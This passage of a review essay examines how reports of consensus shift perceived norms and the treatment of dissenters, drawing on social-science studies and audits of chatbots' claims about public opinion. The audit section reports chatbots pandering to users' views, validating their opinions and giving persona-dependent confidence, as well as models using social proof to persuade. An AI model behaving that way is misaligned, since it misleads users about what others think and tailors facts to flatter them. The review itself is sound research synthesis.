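Perceived norms moved in both studies, but personal attitudes moved only in the one with the invented forecast. Some readers of the forecast may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. People who lived through the real ruling had already heard years of argument about same-sex marriage, and the ruling gave them few new reasons to change their minds. It is also hard to say what moved the perceived norm in the second study, because everyone in it had heard the news. Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views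 Toward Abortion Change?* suggests that people may have trusted the Court to know which way opinion was moving. They may equally have noticed how everyone around them reacted.

A later ruling helps separate these explanations. In 2022 the Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that had established a constitutional right to abortion, although most Americans supported legal access. Clark, Paluck and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights*, ran surveys before a draft of the ruling leaked, after the leak and after the official release. Between the leak and the release, perceived public support for legal abortion rose by 2.4 percentage points among people they interviewed repeatedly and by 2.0 points between separate samples. Americans' actual support had grown by only about 6 points in the previous decade.

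If people had treated the ruling as a report of public opinion, their estimates should have fallen. Clark and colleagues think that people responded instead to the coverage, including widely shared polls showing that most Americans disagreed with the Court. Moral opposition to abortion did not change in either data set. Support for legal access rose by 2.6 points in the separate samples but did not change significantly among people interviewed repeatedly. Democrats' ratings of the Court's legitimacy fell by about 11 points. Users who dislike a consensus reported by a chatbot might similarly think less of the chatbot, though in a private conversation they would have no news coverage to weigh against its report.

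An average can also stay the same while people move in opposite directions. Fontana and Braman (2012) report an experiment from shortly before the 2010 midterm elections in which people's views on a constitutional issue became more extreme in reaction to a Supreme Court decision. After the abortion leak, Republicans likewise became more supportive of overturning *Roe*, by 5.7 points in the repeated interviews and 12.2 points in the separate samples.

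Personal attitudes may also take longer than a few months to change. McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S.* describes a study in which anti-gay bias declined more sharply in states that had passed same-sex marriage legislation. Those states may have been changing faster for other reasons. This research measured perceived norms, personal attitudes and opinions of the Court, so it covers the second and third steps of the chain but not how people treated those who disagreed with a ruling.

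### A radio drama in Rwanda

Radio broadcasts encouraged the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, in which about three quarters of the Tutsi minority died. Ten years later, the organization LaBenevolencija produced a radio soap opera, *New Dawn*, to promote reconciliation. Paluck (2009), in *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, tested it on 480 adults in 12 communities. She matched the communities in pairs and randomly chose one of each pair to hear *New Dawn*; the other heard a soap opera about health. Every month for a year, research assistants played four 20-minute episodes to each group.

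The characters in *New Dawn* explained, for example, that mass violence builds up gradually and that bystanders share responsibility for it. Listeners were no more likely than the control group to believe these lessons, and they were somewhat less likely to believe that people can recover from trauma. But when asked about norms, they were more likely to say that people should speak up when they disagree with someone, and less likely to say they would tell their children to marry within their own regional, religious or ethnic group. For someone who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of giving that advice, a year of *New Dawn* lowered the chance to roughly 40%.

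Behavior changed as well. When the study ended, the researchers gave each community a stereo and a set of cassettes to share, and quietly took notes while people discussed how to manage them. In the control communities, someone typically proposed handing the stereo to the local authority and the rest agreed. Only one dissenting opinion was voiced in those six discussions, compared with seven in the communities that had heard *New Dawn*. This suggests that a perceived norm that people should speak their minds can protect dissent. However, Paluck counted how often people objected and did not measure how others treated them for objecting.

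This experiment does not cleanly separate norms from beliefs. Some of the questions about norms asked what the respondent would do, or what "we" should do, so the answers may partly reflect personal opinion. Paluck called for finer measures. She also could not tell whether a new norm led people to speak up or hearing others speak up changed the norm. And because people listened in groups, each knew that their neighbors had heard the same program.

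### Reports of what peers think

A consensus statement resembles a poll result more than a court ruling or a soap opera. Stangor, Sechrist and Jost (2001), in *Changing racial beliefs by providing consensus information*, asked white Americans to estimate what others believed about African Americans, then told them that the others' beliefs differed from their estimates, which changed the participants' own beliefs. The change was larger when the others belonged to the participants' own group, and it persisted in an apparently unrelated session a week later.

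*When are intergroup attitudes based on perceived consensus information?* (2007) reviews experiments in which participants became more positive toward African Americans when they learned that others held more favorable stereotypes than they had thought, and more negative when they learned that others held less favorable ones. In a further experiment by Stangor and colleagues, people who heard that others shared their stereotypes became harder to persuade out of them. A chatbot user who already thinks animal testing is wrong and learns that most people agree is in a similar position. The 2007 article also describes research in which people who learned that others shared their prejudices were more likely to act on them, as shown by an unobtrusive measure of behavior.

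One reason personal beliefs changed here, when attitudes to marriage and abortion hardly did, may be that stereotypes are partly claims of fact. In a similar experiment by Rahimi and Strube, participants estimated how common various characteristics were among African Americans, and other people's answers to such a question are a kind of evidence. Familiarity matters too. Among 72 students in the 2007 article, personal attitudes tracked the perceived attitudes of classmates more closely for social groups that the students seldom met. In a second study, people were more likely to want and use consensus information about unfamiliar groups, and receiving it made them more confident in their attitudes. A chatbot may therefore sway users more easily on an unfamiliar moral question than on abortion.

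Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and their co-workers tested how much people's moral judgments change when their perception of a norm changes. Participants rated behaviors such as cheating on a test or stealing a coworker's lunch, then rated them again after reading that either 20% or 80% of the people in the scenario were doing the same. In the five studies that measured changes, the two versions moved participants' estimates of other people's approval 24 to 30 points apart on a 100-point scale, but moved their own moral ratings only 1 to 6 points apart. When the researchers pooled the results, learning that a behavior was common raised its perceived approval by 0.81 standard deviations and left personal moral judgments practically unchanged (0.007).

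These figures may understate the effect of a consensus statement. The participants learned what others did rather than what others thought was right, and people who have just given a moral rating may want to appear consistent. Still, the figures suggest that changing perceived norms changes moral views only a little. In the invented example of the whole chain, the user's own view moved three tenths as far as the perceived norm. If it moves only a tenth as far, the final effect on the treatment of dissenters falls from 0.045 to 0.015 standard deviations, and an experiment would need about 70,000 people in each group instead of nearly 7,800. If consensus statements do noticeably change how people treat dissenters, they probably do so mainly through something other than the user's own moral view.

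A study in Saudi Arabia shows that correcting people's beliefs about what others think can change behavior in a group where most already hold the relevant opinion. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, surveyed 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in sessions of 30 men from the same area. Answering anonymously, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. In an example of pluralistic ignorance, about three quarters underestimated how many others in their session had agreed, even though the average participant knew half of the other men there.

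The researchers told a random half of the men the true number. Every man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching app. Among the men who weren't told, 23% chose the app, and the share was 9 percentage points higher among those who were. The increase came from men who had underestimated the support. Three to five months later, about 16% of the wives of informed men had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other wives. The informed men also still gave higher estimates of their neighbors' approval than the other men did.

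Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott did not ask the men for their own opinions again, so some may have changed their minds. But the effect was just as large excluding the men who had originally disapproved, so most of it probably came from men acting on an opinion they already held. They had thought they were in a minority, and the information made that opinion safer to act on. The experiment did not measure how they treated men who disagreed with them.

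The researchers also worked with a survey company that was recruiting about 300 women for a one-day job. When the company told women that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home, the share who chose higher-paid work outside the home rose from 18% to about 33%.

### Judging people with unpopular opinions

Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020), in *From Extreme to Mainstream*, come closest to measuring how a perceived norm affects the treatment of dissenters. They first recruited 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh area and offered them money to let the researchers donate to a strongly anti-immigration organization on their behalf. Beforehand, some participants read that Donald Trump had won the 2016 presidential election in the metropolitan area, and others read that Hillary Clinton had won in the county. Both statements were true. Half the participants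 expected other people from their area to see their decision, and half expected it to stay anonymous.

Participants who had read about Clinton's victory were less willing to donate in public than in private. Among those who had read about Trump's victory, this difference disappeared because more of them donated in public, while the rate of private donations did not change. The news apparently made people who were already hostile to immigration more comfortable showing it, without making anyone more hostile.

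The researchers then asked roughly 1,800 Democrats to divide $2 between themselves and one of the donors. Each Democrat learned that the donor had given money to the anti-immigration organization, whether the donation was public or private, and whether Trump or Clinton had won in the donor's area. The Democrats gave similar amounts in three of the four combinations and significantly more when the donation was public and Trump had won the area.

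Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin attribute this leniency to what the Democrats could infer from a public donation. In an area where few people are hostile to immigrants, nobody has to pretend to be, so anyone who donates in public must mean it. Where hostility is common, some donors may only be trying to fit in. In an invented example, 60% of the people in a town are hostile to immigrants and donate in public, and a quarter of the remaining 40% also donate to avoid standing out. The chance that a public donor is hostile is then 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%, compared with 100% in a town where only hostile people donate. A public donation is therefore weaker evidence of the donor's hostility, even though hostility is more widespread.

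A consensus statement could remove this excuse. If a chatbot convinces a user that almost everyone condemns animal testing, a colleague who defends it cannot be going along with the crowd, and the user may judge the colleague more harshly without feeling more strongly about the testing. The experiment supports only part of this argument. The Democrats were more generous when the opinion they disliked was popular, but they did not punish public donors in Clinton areas more than private donors. They also learned about opinion in the donor's area, whereas a chatbot that mentions "most people" is usually describing society as a whole.

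The election news also affected two kinds of tolerance in opposite ways. It made Democrats kinder to someone whose views they rejected, but in Pittsburgh it made people more willing to openly support an anti-immigration organization. A chatbot study that measured only tolerance toward dissenters, or only tolerance toward the group those dissenters dislike, would miss one of these effects.

### Punishing dissent from a norm one rejects

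The Democrats were judging someone they disagreed with, but people sometimes also punish others for breaking a norm they privately dislike themselves. The sociologists Damon Centola, Robb Willer and Michael Macy modeled how this can happen in *The Emperor's Dilemma* (2005). The title refers to the fairy tale in which everyone praises a naked emperor's clothes.

In the model, a few simulated agents sincerely support a norm. The rest reject it, some more firmly than others. At each step, an agent looks at its neighbors and decides whether to comply with the norm and whether to enforce it by pressuring others. The pressure on an agent is the share of its neighbors who enforce the norm, minus the share who enforce the opposite. An agent who rejects the norm complies when this pressure exceeds the strength of its conviction. Enforcing takes effort, so the agent enforces the norm only when the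 pressure exceeds its conviction and that effort combined. Sincere supporters enforce the norm when enough of their neighbors break it to make the effort worthwhile.

Suppose the enforcement cost is 0.2 and everyone has eight neighbors. Ann rejects the norm with a conviction of 0.1, so she complies when the pressure is above 0.1 and enforces when it is above 0.3. Three of her neighbors are sincere supporters who enforce the norm, and nobody enforces the opposite. The pressure on her is 3/8, or 0.375, so she complies and starts enforcing. Ben rejects the norm with a conviction of 0.25 and lives next to Ann and the same three supporters. Those three are enough to make him comply but not enforce, since he enforces only when the pressure is above 0.45. Once Ann joins them, the pressure on him rises to 4/8, or 0.5, and he starts enforcing too, although both he and Ann still reject the norm.

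If everyone in a population of 1,000 could observe everyone else, those three supporters would exert a pressure of about 0.003, and nobody like Ann or Ben would respond. Centola and his colleagues found that enforcement could not spread in this way through a fully connected population but could when agents saw only their neighbors. Adding ties between distant agents made this spread less likely. If one of the three supporters Ann observed were replaced from the start by a faraway friend who did not enforce the norm, the pressure on her would be 2/8, or 0.25. She would comply but not enforce, and Ben would not start enforcing either.

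The model assumes that strong enough pressure makes people enforce a norm they dislike. In *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (2009), Willer, Ko Kuwabara and Macy proposed that people criticize those who refuse to comply in order to seem sincere, because compliance alone may look like giving in to pressure. In two experiments, a wine tasting and an evaluation of an academic text, participants who had gone along with a group's judgment under social pressure then publicly criticized the one person who had not. In a third study, observers took enforcement as a sign that the enforcer really supported the norm.

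This behavior requires an audience, but no change in a person's moral view or in perceived objectivity. A user alone with a chatbot has no audience, but the chatbot's statement could still matter later if it leads the user to expect that colleagues would disapprove of anyone who seemed soft on animal testing. To look sincere, the user might then criticize the colleague who defends it, even if most of the people listening privately agreed with her. An experiment that measures tolerance with an anonymous questionnaire right after the conversation would not detect this.

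A true report could have the opposite effect. The model's agents respond only to pressure, so learning what the others privately think would change nothing. Real people are probably more responsive, as the Saudi men were when they learned that most of the others agreed with them.

### How far the comparison with a chatbot goes

Whether reporting a norm makes people more tolerant depends on the norm. When Saudi men learned that their peers were more permissive than they had thought, more of them helped their wives look for work. Where most people are hostile to a minority, an equally accurate report could make hostility easier to express. Even a chatbot that never misstated public opinion could therefore make some users less tolerant.

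The effect also depends on which opinion the report describes. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely replicated the finding that people underestimate support for women's work. But the pattern was markedly different for questions about how women's work affects the family. Someone can believe that women should be free to work and also worry about the effect on their children. A chatbot that reported only one of these majorities would give a one-sided picture, even if its figure was right.

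The effect also depends on the source. PoliSciData, a political science website, summarizes an experiment in which anti-immigrant statements weakened perceived norms of tolerance more when researchers attributed them to mainstream politicians than when they attributed the same statements to radical-right politicians. Perhaps people expect such statements from radicals and learn little from them, while a mainstream politician risks losing votes by making them. A chatbot has no voters to lose and belongs to no community, so it cannot serve as an example of what people like the user think, as a fellow student can. Its statement is informative only if the user believes it has good evidence about public opinion.

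Court rulings and election results are also public. People hear about them and know that others have too, which helps them predict how others will react. A user who reads a consensus statement alone doesn't know whether others have seen it. But a signal can change behavior without a public announcement. The Saudi men received their information in an anonymous online survey, and it still affected what they did months later.

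Of these signals, the Saudi feedback is probably the most similar to a chatbot's remark, because it was a short written report of other people's opinions. But it was much more precise than a chatbot's "most people." The men learned how many people in their own session had agreed with a specific sentence, just after answering the same question themselves.

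## Audits of what chatbots say about public belief

Researchers audit chatbots by putting fixed questions to a model and measuring its answers. These audits can show how often chatbots make consensus statements, whether the statements are accurate, and whether different users get the same ones. Because audits have no human participants, they can't show whether anyone believes the statements or changes their views as a result.

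The evidence is strongest on how accurately chatbots describe public belief and weakest on how often they describe it. Most of it comes from tests of models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta released between 2023 and 2025 and have since replaced, so the exact error rates are dated.

### How often chatbots mention what others think

No one appears to have published a count of phrases such as "most people" in real conversations about moral questions. Researchers could start one with WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. A search for "most people" would miss similar phrases such as "it is widely accepted that". It would also return many sentences about topics other than morality, so someone would have to read the results.

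*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda for chatbots that present more than one voice, names "manufactured consensus" as a risk. But the evidence under that heading is about political bias, flattery and persuasion, and doesn't include a count of chatbots' claims about public opinion.

In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) come closest to counting what chatbots say about public belief. They simulated 6,000 conversations with five models: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3. Each conversation began with a question adapted from a popular Reddit post, and a model playing the user replied in a set style, such as arguing or venting. Another model then labeled each chatbot reply with up to three persuasion techniques from a list of 40.

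Nearly every reply (7,654 of 7,657) contained at least one technique, most often an appeal to logic (69% of replies). Two techniques on the list resemble a consensus statement. Social proof mentions how many others have done something, as in "Millions of people have been where you are", and an appeal to injunctive norms invokes what others approve of. Neither was among the six most common. Poungpeth and colleagues list injunctive norms among several techniques that Reddit users employed but that were "rare or absent" in the models' replies. Appeals to injunctive norms must have been rare rather than absent, because threats were the only technique that appeared in the Reddit users' replies and never in the models'.

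This suggests that chatbots seldom appeal to public opinion in everyday conversation, but the audit could easily have missed a remark like the one about animal testing. A labeler that can name only three techniques will probably leave out a short sentence at the end of a long answer. The questions also came from forums on marketing, mental health, politics and simple explanations of science, where users rarely ask whether something is morally wrong. One political question was whether Jared Kushner had abandoned a national COVID-19 testing plan.

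Models mention other people far more when told to win an argument. *Mind What You Ask For* (Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2025) examined attempts by 12 models to change a person's mind about issues such as abortion and the death penalty. Four judges read 517 of the responses, and at least three judges found social proof in 59% of those responses, more than any other technique. The models, which ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now dated. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents tried to persuade one another and cited group support in about half of their messages.

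The rate in ordinary moral advice is probably well below these figures, since most users don't ask a chatbot to change their minds. It could rise when a chatbot takes a side, so it may depend on developers' rules about giving opinions.

Chatbots can also suggest that something is socially acceptable without mentioning other people. In *What does AI consider praiseworthy?*, Peterson (2024) gives the example of a user telling GPT-4o that they are thinking of campaigning for a presidential candidate. The reply began "That's great!" for Joe Biden, but for Donald Trump it called campaigning "a significant decision". These two replies from 2024 are only an illustration. Some users may take a chatbot's praise as a sign of what people generally approve of, but a count of consensus statements would leave it out because praise is not a claim about the public.

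### Do language models project?

People tend to overestimate how many others share their choices, which is called the false consensus effect, and models learn from text that people wrote. In *People will agree what I think*, Choi, Hong and Kim (2025) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, LLaMA 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B for this effect between February and June 2024. They used four stories from the 1977 paper by Ross, Greene and House, including the one about term papers, and had each model play 40 different students.

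When the models chose freely, they nearly always gave the same answer. All 40 of GPT-4's students, for instance, preferred individual papers. To get two groups to compare, the researchers therefore told the model which option it had chosen, then asked what percentage of the general public would agree. If the model projects its choice onto the public, it should estimate more support for individual papers when told it chose them than when told it chose group papers. The table shows this difference in percentage points, alongside the human results from 1977.

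| Story | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | LLaMA 2 | Mixtral | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term paper | 0.3 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 0.9 | 21.5 |
| Supermarket | 8.3 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 40.5 | 18.3 |
| Traffic ticket | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 20.1 |
| Space program | 20.0 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 3.3 | 17.2 |

Choi and colleagues conclude that language models show the effect, though usually more weakly than humans. The models' results were also erratic. In the table, the human differences all lie between 17 and 22 points, while Mixtral's range from less than 1 to more than 40. No model showed a reliable effect in all four stories.

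The researchers assigned the choices, so the experiment shows how a model's estimate of public opinion changes when a prompt attributes a view to the model. It does not show that a model exaggerates support for views it would express unprompted. The stories also involved everyday decisions with no accepted right answer, so they provide little evidence of how these models would describe opinion on murder or animal testing.

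At least 98% of the models' estimates of support for the first option in each story fell between 20% and 80%. Models that don't give extreme percentages will rarely report near-unanimity where there is none, but they will also understate it where it exists. GPT-4 estimated support for individual papers at about 60% whichever option the researchers assigned. Among the original Stanford students, support was 80%, although GPT-4 was estimating the general public's view rather than theirs.

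### Estimating what other societies value

Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, tested models' estimates of moral opinion more directly by comparing them with survey answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries. Dolan (2026) describes the method in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*. The survey asked people to rate statements about six moral values: care, equality, proportionality (fair reward for merit), loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers then asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each country would rate the same statements, and ran similar tests with models from Meta and Google.

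The models overestimated how much people care about moral matters in Western countries such as the United States and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The errors were largest for the Middle East and Sub-Saharan Africa. In most countries, the models underestimated how much people value purity and equality. The researchers then surveyed another 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries and questioned the models in the local languages, but the models still underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations.

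The original survey took place online, so its participants may have been more educated and better connected than others in their countries, which could explain part of the mismatch. The GPT versions are also dated. Still, a second survey that used a different theory of morality and covered 63 countries produced the same pattern. A user in Cairo who asks what most Egyptians believe therefore has more reason to doubt the answer than a user in Toronto who asks about Canadians, although the Canadian answer may be wrong too.

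Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, found a related problem in GPT-4o mini's own moral judgments. They gave the model questions from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study that ask whether an action can ever be justified, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). They asked each question ten times in every language the surveys had used, and combined the answers into a score for each country.

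The model's answers varied by language, but they made Western and non-Western countries look more alike than the surveys did. On abortion, divorce and homosexuality, its scores clustered around values typical of Western countries. It condemned cheating on taxes and dodging fares almost everywhere, and more severely than most populations do. On political violence, however, it exaggerated the differences between countries.

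Vicario and colleagues measured the model's own moral views, as do comparisons of chatbot verdicts with unanimous Reddit judgments. They never asked the model what the public believes, so their results are relevant to consensus statements only if a model's account of public opinion follows its own judgments. If it does, a chatbot could present a largely Western opinion to a user outside the West as what most people in that user's country think.

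### Asking for a percentage instead of a typical person

A model may estimate public opinion better when asked for percentages than when asked to answer as a member of the public. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) tested GPT-4o mini on 84 policy questions from a 2022 survey of about 60,000 Americans. They divided the respondents into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology. In one method, the model answered each question 20 times as a member of a group, such as a conservative white woman. In the other, it estimated what percentage of the group would choose each answer.

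The direct percentages were closer to the survey in 77% of the combinations. The role-played answers were far too uniform. If 60% of a group support a policy, a model role-playing a typical member may still answer "support" all 20 times. On average, role-play understated the spread of opinion about ten times as much as the direct method overstated it.

Gong and colleagues studied whether AI could help pollsters, but their result suggests one way a chatbot could exaggerate agreement in conversation. If "most people think animal testing is wrong" comes from something like picturing a typical person, the model has no estimate of how many people disagree. Asking for a percentage might reveal the disagreement, but no audit appears to have compared a chatbot's claims about "most people" with the percentages it gives when asked.

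### Two answers to "what do people think?"

Consensus statements can also go wrong because "what people think" can mean either people's own views or what they believe others think. A survey in 125 countries asked nearly 130,000 people whether they would give 1% of their household income each month to fight global warming, and how many others in their country they thought would do so. Worldwide, 69% were willing, but people guessed that only 43% were, an example of pluralistic ignorance.

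Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, tested whether models could predict people's guesses about others' support for climate action. The accuracy in the title refers to predictions of these guesses, such as the 43%. The researchers queried Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash between November 2025 and January 2026.

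The prompts varied in how much information they gave the models. The shortest gave only the name of the country. A longer one added the share of people who were actually willing to pay, and the longest also included facts such as average age, religiosity, income and temperature. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| Model | Country name only | Name and actual willingness | All information |
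|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.6 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.1 | 5.4 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.0 | 13.8 | 13.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0 | 14.9 | 14.8 |

Claude's error of about 5 points matched that of ordinary statistical models the researchers fitted to the survey. The figures for all information come from repeated tests on a fifth of the countries, so small differences between columns mean little. All four models were more accurate for richer countries and for those where more people use the internet.

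GPT-4o mini and Gemini became less accurate when given the number of people who were actually willing to pay. Powdthavee and Geiger explain that the models gave that figure too much weight. Their answers mixed people's own willingness with their beliefs about others' willingness. Given all the information, the models predicted that people underestimate others' willingness by an average of 15 and 14 points respectively, while the real gap across countries was 29.

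This happened even though the prompt specified that the model was estimating "people's **beliefs** about others' willingness, not the actual willingness itself." Someone chatting about climate change is more likely to ask "What do people think about paying to fight global warming?", which could refer to either.

In Argentina, 62% of respondents were willing to give 1% of their income, but their average guess about other people's willingness was about 38%, or 24 points too low. A chatbot that relied on the poll results would tell an Argentine user that most people are willing to pay, while one that relied on what Argentines assume about one another would reinforce a common mistake by telling the user that most are not. Training text probably includes both reports of such polls and complaints that nobody else is willing to pay.

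The researchers also checked whether the models had memorized the survey, which was public by the time of the test. When they attached the wrong country names to the data, the errors hardly changed, so the models seem to have worked mainly from the information in the prompt. In another test, on 24 American perception gaps about climate policies, the average error was 4 points for Llama, 8 for Claude and 17 for GPT-4o mini, while Gemini gave no predictions.

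An error of 5 percentage points can make a chatbot wrong about what "most" people believe. If 52% of a country hold a view and a model estimates 47%, it will wrongly report that most people don't hold it. When true support is 80%, the same error doesn't change which side has the majority. Consensus statements are therefore least reliable on closely divided questions, where a mistaken one would also make the most people look like dissenters.

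*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) shows how a model can mistake public conformity for private agreement. In its simulated groups, 80% of the AI agents privately opposed a policy, but many went along with it in discussion. The researchers then asked the dissenting agents what share of the group privately opposed the policy. Agents running on GPT-4o mini estimated 66% on average, and those on GPT-4o estimated 49%. The paper also reports an average of 42% for a newer model, Kimi-K2.7, but in the same table only 0.1% of that model's agents guessed below 50%, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

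A chatbot trained on public writing could make a similar mistake about public opinion. If people who defend animal testing seldom post about it, they will be underrepresented in the training text, and the chatbot may underestimate how common they are. The comparison is only suggestive, because the simulated agents had observed one short discussion, whereas a chatbot's training text also includes anonymous polls.

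### Sentences without a number

Chatbots can describe public opinion with generics, which are sentences that make a claim about a whole category without a word such as "some" or "most". "People believe that animal testing is wrong" is an example. Generics allow many exceptions. "Ducks lay eggs" is true even though male ducks don't. Strictly speaking, then, "people believe" gives the user very little information about how many people hold the belief.

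Readers tend to take generics, such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events", as broad claims. In *Generics in science communication* (Peters and Bertazzoli, 2026), 432 people read conclusions from psychology and medicine in three forms: generic, past-tense and hedged. They rated how widely each conclusion applied on a five-point scale, from only the people studied to all people. Generics scored 0.36 points higher than past-tense sentences and 0.30 higher than hedged ones. Laypeople also read the conclusions more broadly than psychologists and biomedical researchers did.

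The researchers gave the same task to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, which rated the conclusions as even more widely applicable than laypeople did, by 0.25 and 0.53 points respectively. Peters and Bertazzoli note that language models often use generics when they summarize scientific texts. A chatbot might therefore turn "55% of 1,000 American adults said that animal testing is wrong" into "people believe that animal testing is wrong", and a user might think this means nearly everyone everywhere.

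The differences are modest, about a third of a point, and none of the sentences in this study were about moral opinion. Readers may discount "people believe" more when they know an issue is controversial.

### Whether users hear the same thing

Chatbots may adapt their answers to the person asking, so different users may hear different mistaken claims about consensus. *AI Pandering* (2026) reports an audit in which AI-played users with different political personas discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with ChatGPT and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. The personas never stated their ideology, but the chatbots detected it.

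The chatbots moved toward the user's initial view in 60–90% of the conversations. They also recommended different news sources to different personas and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. They adapted quickly, and most strongly to personas with extreme views. Real users may get similar treatment, since *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* cites research in which sycophantic chatbots validated users' opinions almost 50% more than other people did when judging the same situations.

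*AI Pandering* mainly measured agreement, validation and confidence, so it doesn't establish that chatbots tell each user that most people agree with them. The experiment by Choi and colleagues comes closer, because it measured estimates of public opinion. In a second part, the researchers added arguments for or against the choice they had assigned to the model. Without these arguments, Claude 3 Opus's estimate of support for signing in the supermarket story was 25.5 points higher when it had supposedly chosen to sign than when it had supposedly refused. With arguments against the assigned choice, the estimate was 29.5 points lower when it had supposedly chosen to sign. If current chatbots behave the same way, a user who argues for one side before asking what most people think could affect the answer.

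A simple, direct test could show whether a chatbot adjusts its estimates of public opinion to please the user. An auditor could have one simulated user defend animal testing and another condemn it, then have both ask what percentage of Americans think animal testing is wrong. Any consistent difference between the chatbot's answers would be pandering. No published audit appears to have run this test.

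An analysis by the *Financial Times* found that chatbots pull toward moderate, expert-aligned views. This is compatible with the finding that they pander to users, though the two seem to conflict. Suppose one user's position on immigration is 9 on a scale from 0 to 10, another's is 1, and a chatbot without information about the user would answer at 5. If it answers the first user at 7 and the second at 3, it has moved toward each of them, but both answers are still more moderate than the user's own view. An audit that compares the two answers will detect pandering, while one that compares each answer with the user's opinion will detect moderation. The two users would still disagree about what the chatbot had told them, though less than they disagreed beforehand.

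The way a user words a question can also change the answer, whatever the user believes. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes a study in which Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović gave six chatbots two versions of several policy dilemmas. In one dilemma, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would slightly reduce emissions savings. One version presents the pause as a new proposal, and the other presents it as an existing policy that the staffer might repeal. Across all the dilemmas, the chatbots recommended keeping an existing policy about 70% of the time but adopting a new one only about 34% of the time. Only about 6% of the variation depended on the chatbot.

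Those are recommendations rather than reports of public belief. If chatbots' claims about the public showed the same tendency, people in a country that bans cosmetic testing on animals would hear more about support for the ban than people in a country that is considering one. The difference might be accurate, since public opinion often comes to favor existing laws. An auditor would therefore need local polls to distinguish bias from accurate reporting.

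Smaller changes in wording also affect models' answers. PsyPost describes 2025 research in which models tended to answer "no" to moral questions, even when rephrasing had made "yes" the equivalent answer. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' moral judgments. They argue that earlier conclusions about those judgments do not hold up. The same caution applies to any audit that words each question only one way.

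Even users who type the same words may not be told the same thing about consensus. *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, a set of guidelines from AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated systems, gives an example of two possible answers to a question about reducing traffic congestion. One recommends charging drivers at busy times and adds that the idea "is supported by economic consensus". The other recommends expanding public transit and doesn't mention consensus. Both answers are defensible, but only a user who got the first would learn that experts agree, and neither user would know about the other answer.

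## Surveys and interviews on how people use and understand chatbot answers

When a chatbot tells a user that most people object to animal testing, the user's view of what most people think changes only if they take the remark as evidence about other people. Whether they do depends partly on what they think a chatbot is. Surveys and interviews offer some evidence about this, and about how many people ask chatbots personal or political questions. These studies cover the first two steps of the chain and mostly record what people say about themselves.

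### Expert, summary or one more voice

Some users will take a chatbot's moral remark as a summary of public opinion, like a poll report. Others will take it as one more opinion, from a machine or the company behind it. Still others will take it as the judgment of an expert who knows ethics the way a doctor knows medicine.

Suppose a user guesses that half of all people object to animal testing, and is about as confident as if they had asked 20 people and found 10 objectors. If the user counts the chatbot as one more person who objects, the estimate rises to 11/21, or about 52%. If the user takes its answer as a summary of a poll in which 700 of 1,000 people objected, the estimate rises to 710/1,020, or about 70%.

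If users see a chatbot as an expert on ethics, its answer may make them surer that the testing is wrong without changing their estimate of how many people agree. Researchers who measured only moral opinions could mistake this for conformity to the majority.

The philosopher Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, surveys the strategies people use to judge more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new challenge. Readers can look up a pollster's method or consider a friend's track record on the subject, but they often have neither for a chatbot's claim about "most people".

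### How many people ask, and about what

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* in February 2026. They found that 49% use chatbots and 24% use them daily. In 2024, 33% said they had ever used one, in answer to a slightly different question. Republicans and Democrats are about equally likely to be users, so chatbot answers about public opinion can reach people on both sides of most political disputes.

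Among all adults, 42% use chatbots to search for information, 13% to get news and 10% for emotional support or advice. The survey listed nine uses but had no category for moral or political questions. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to report a friend for cheating might count that as advice, information or neither. The survey also found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries above search results, so a statement about moral consensus could reach people who never open a chatbot.

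People may ask chatbots for advice even if they distrust the answers. According to VnExpress' *One in five Singaporean seek personal advice from AI chatbots*, 87% of survey respondents in Singapore agreed that chatbots can provide misleading information.

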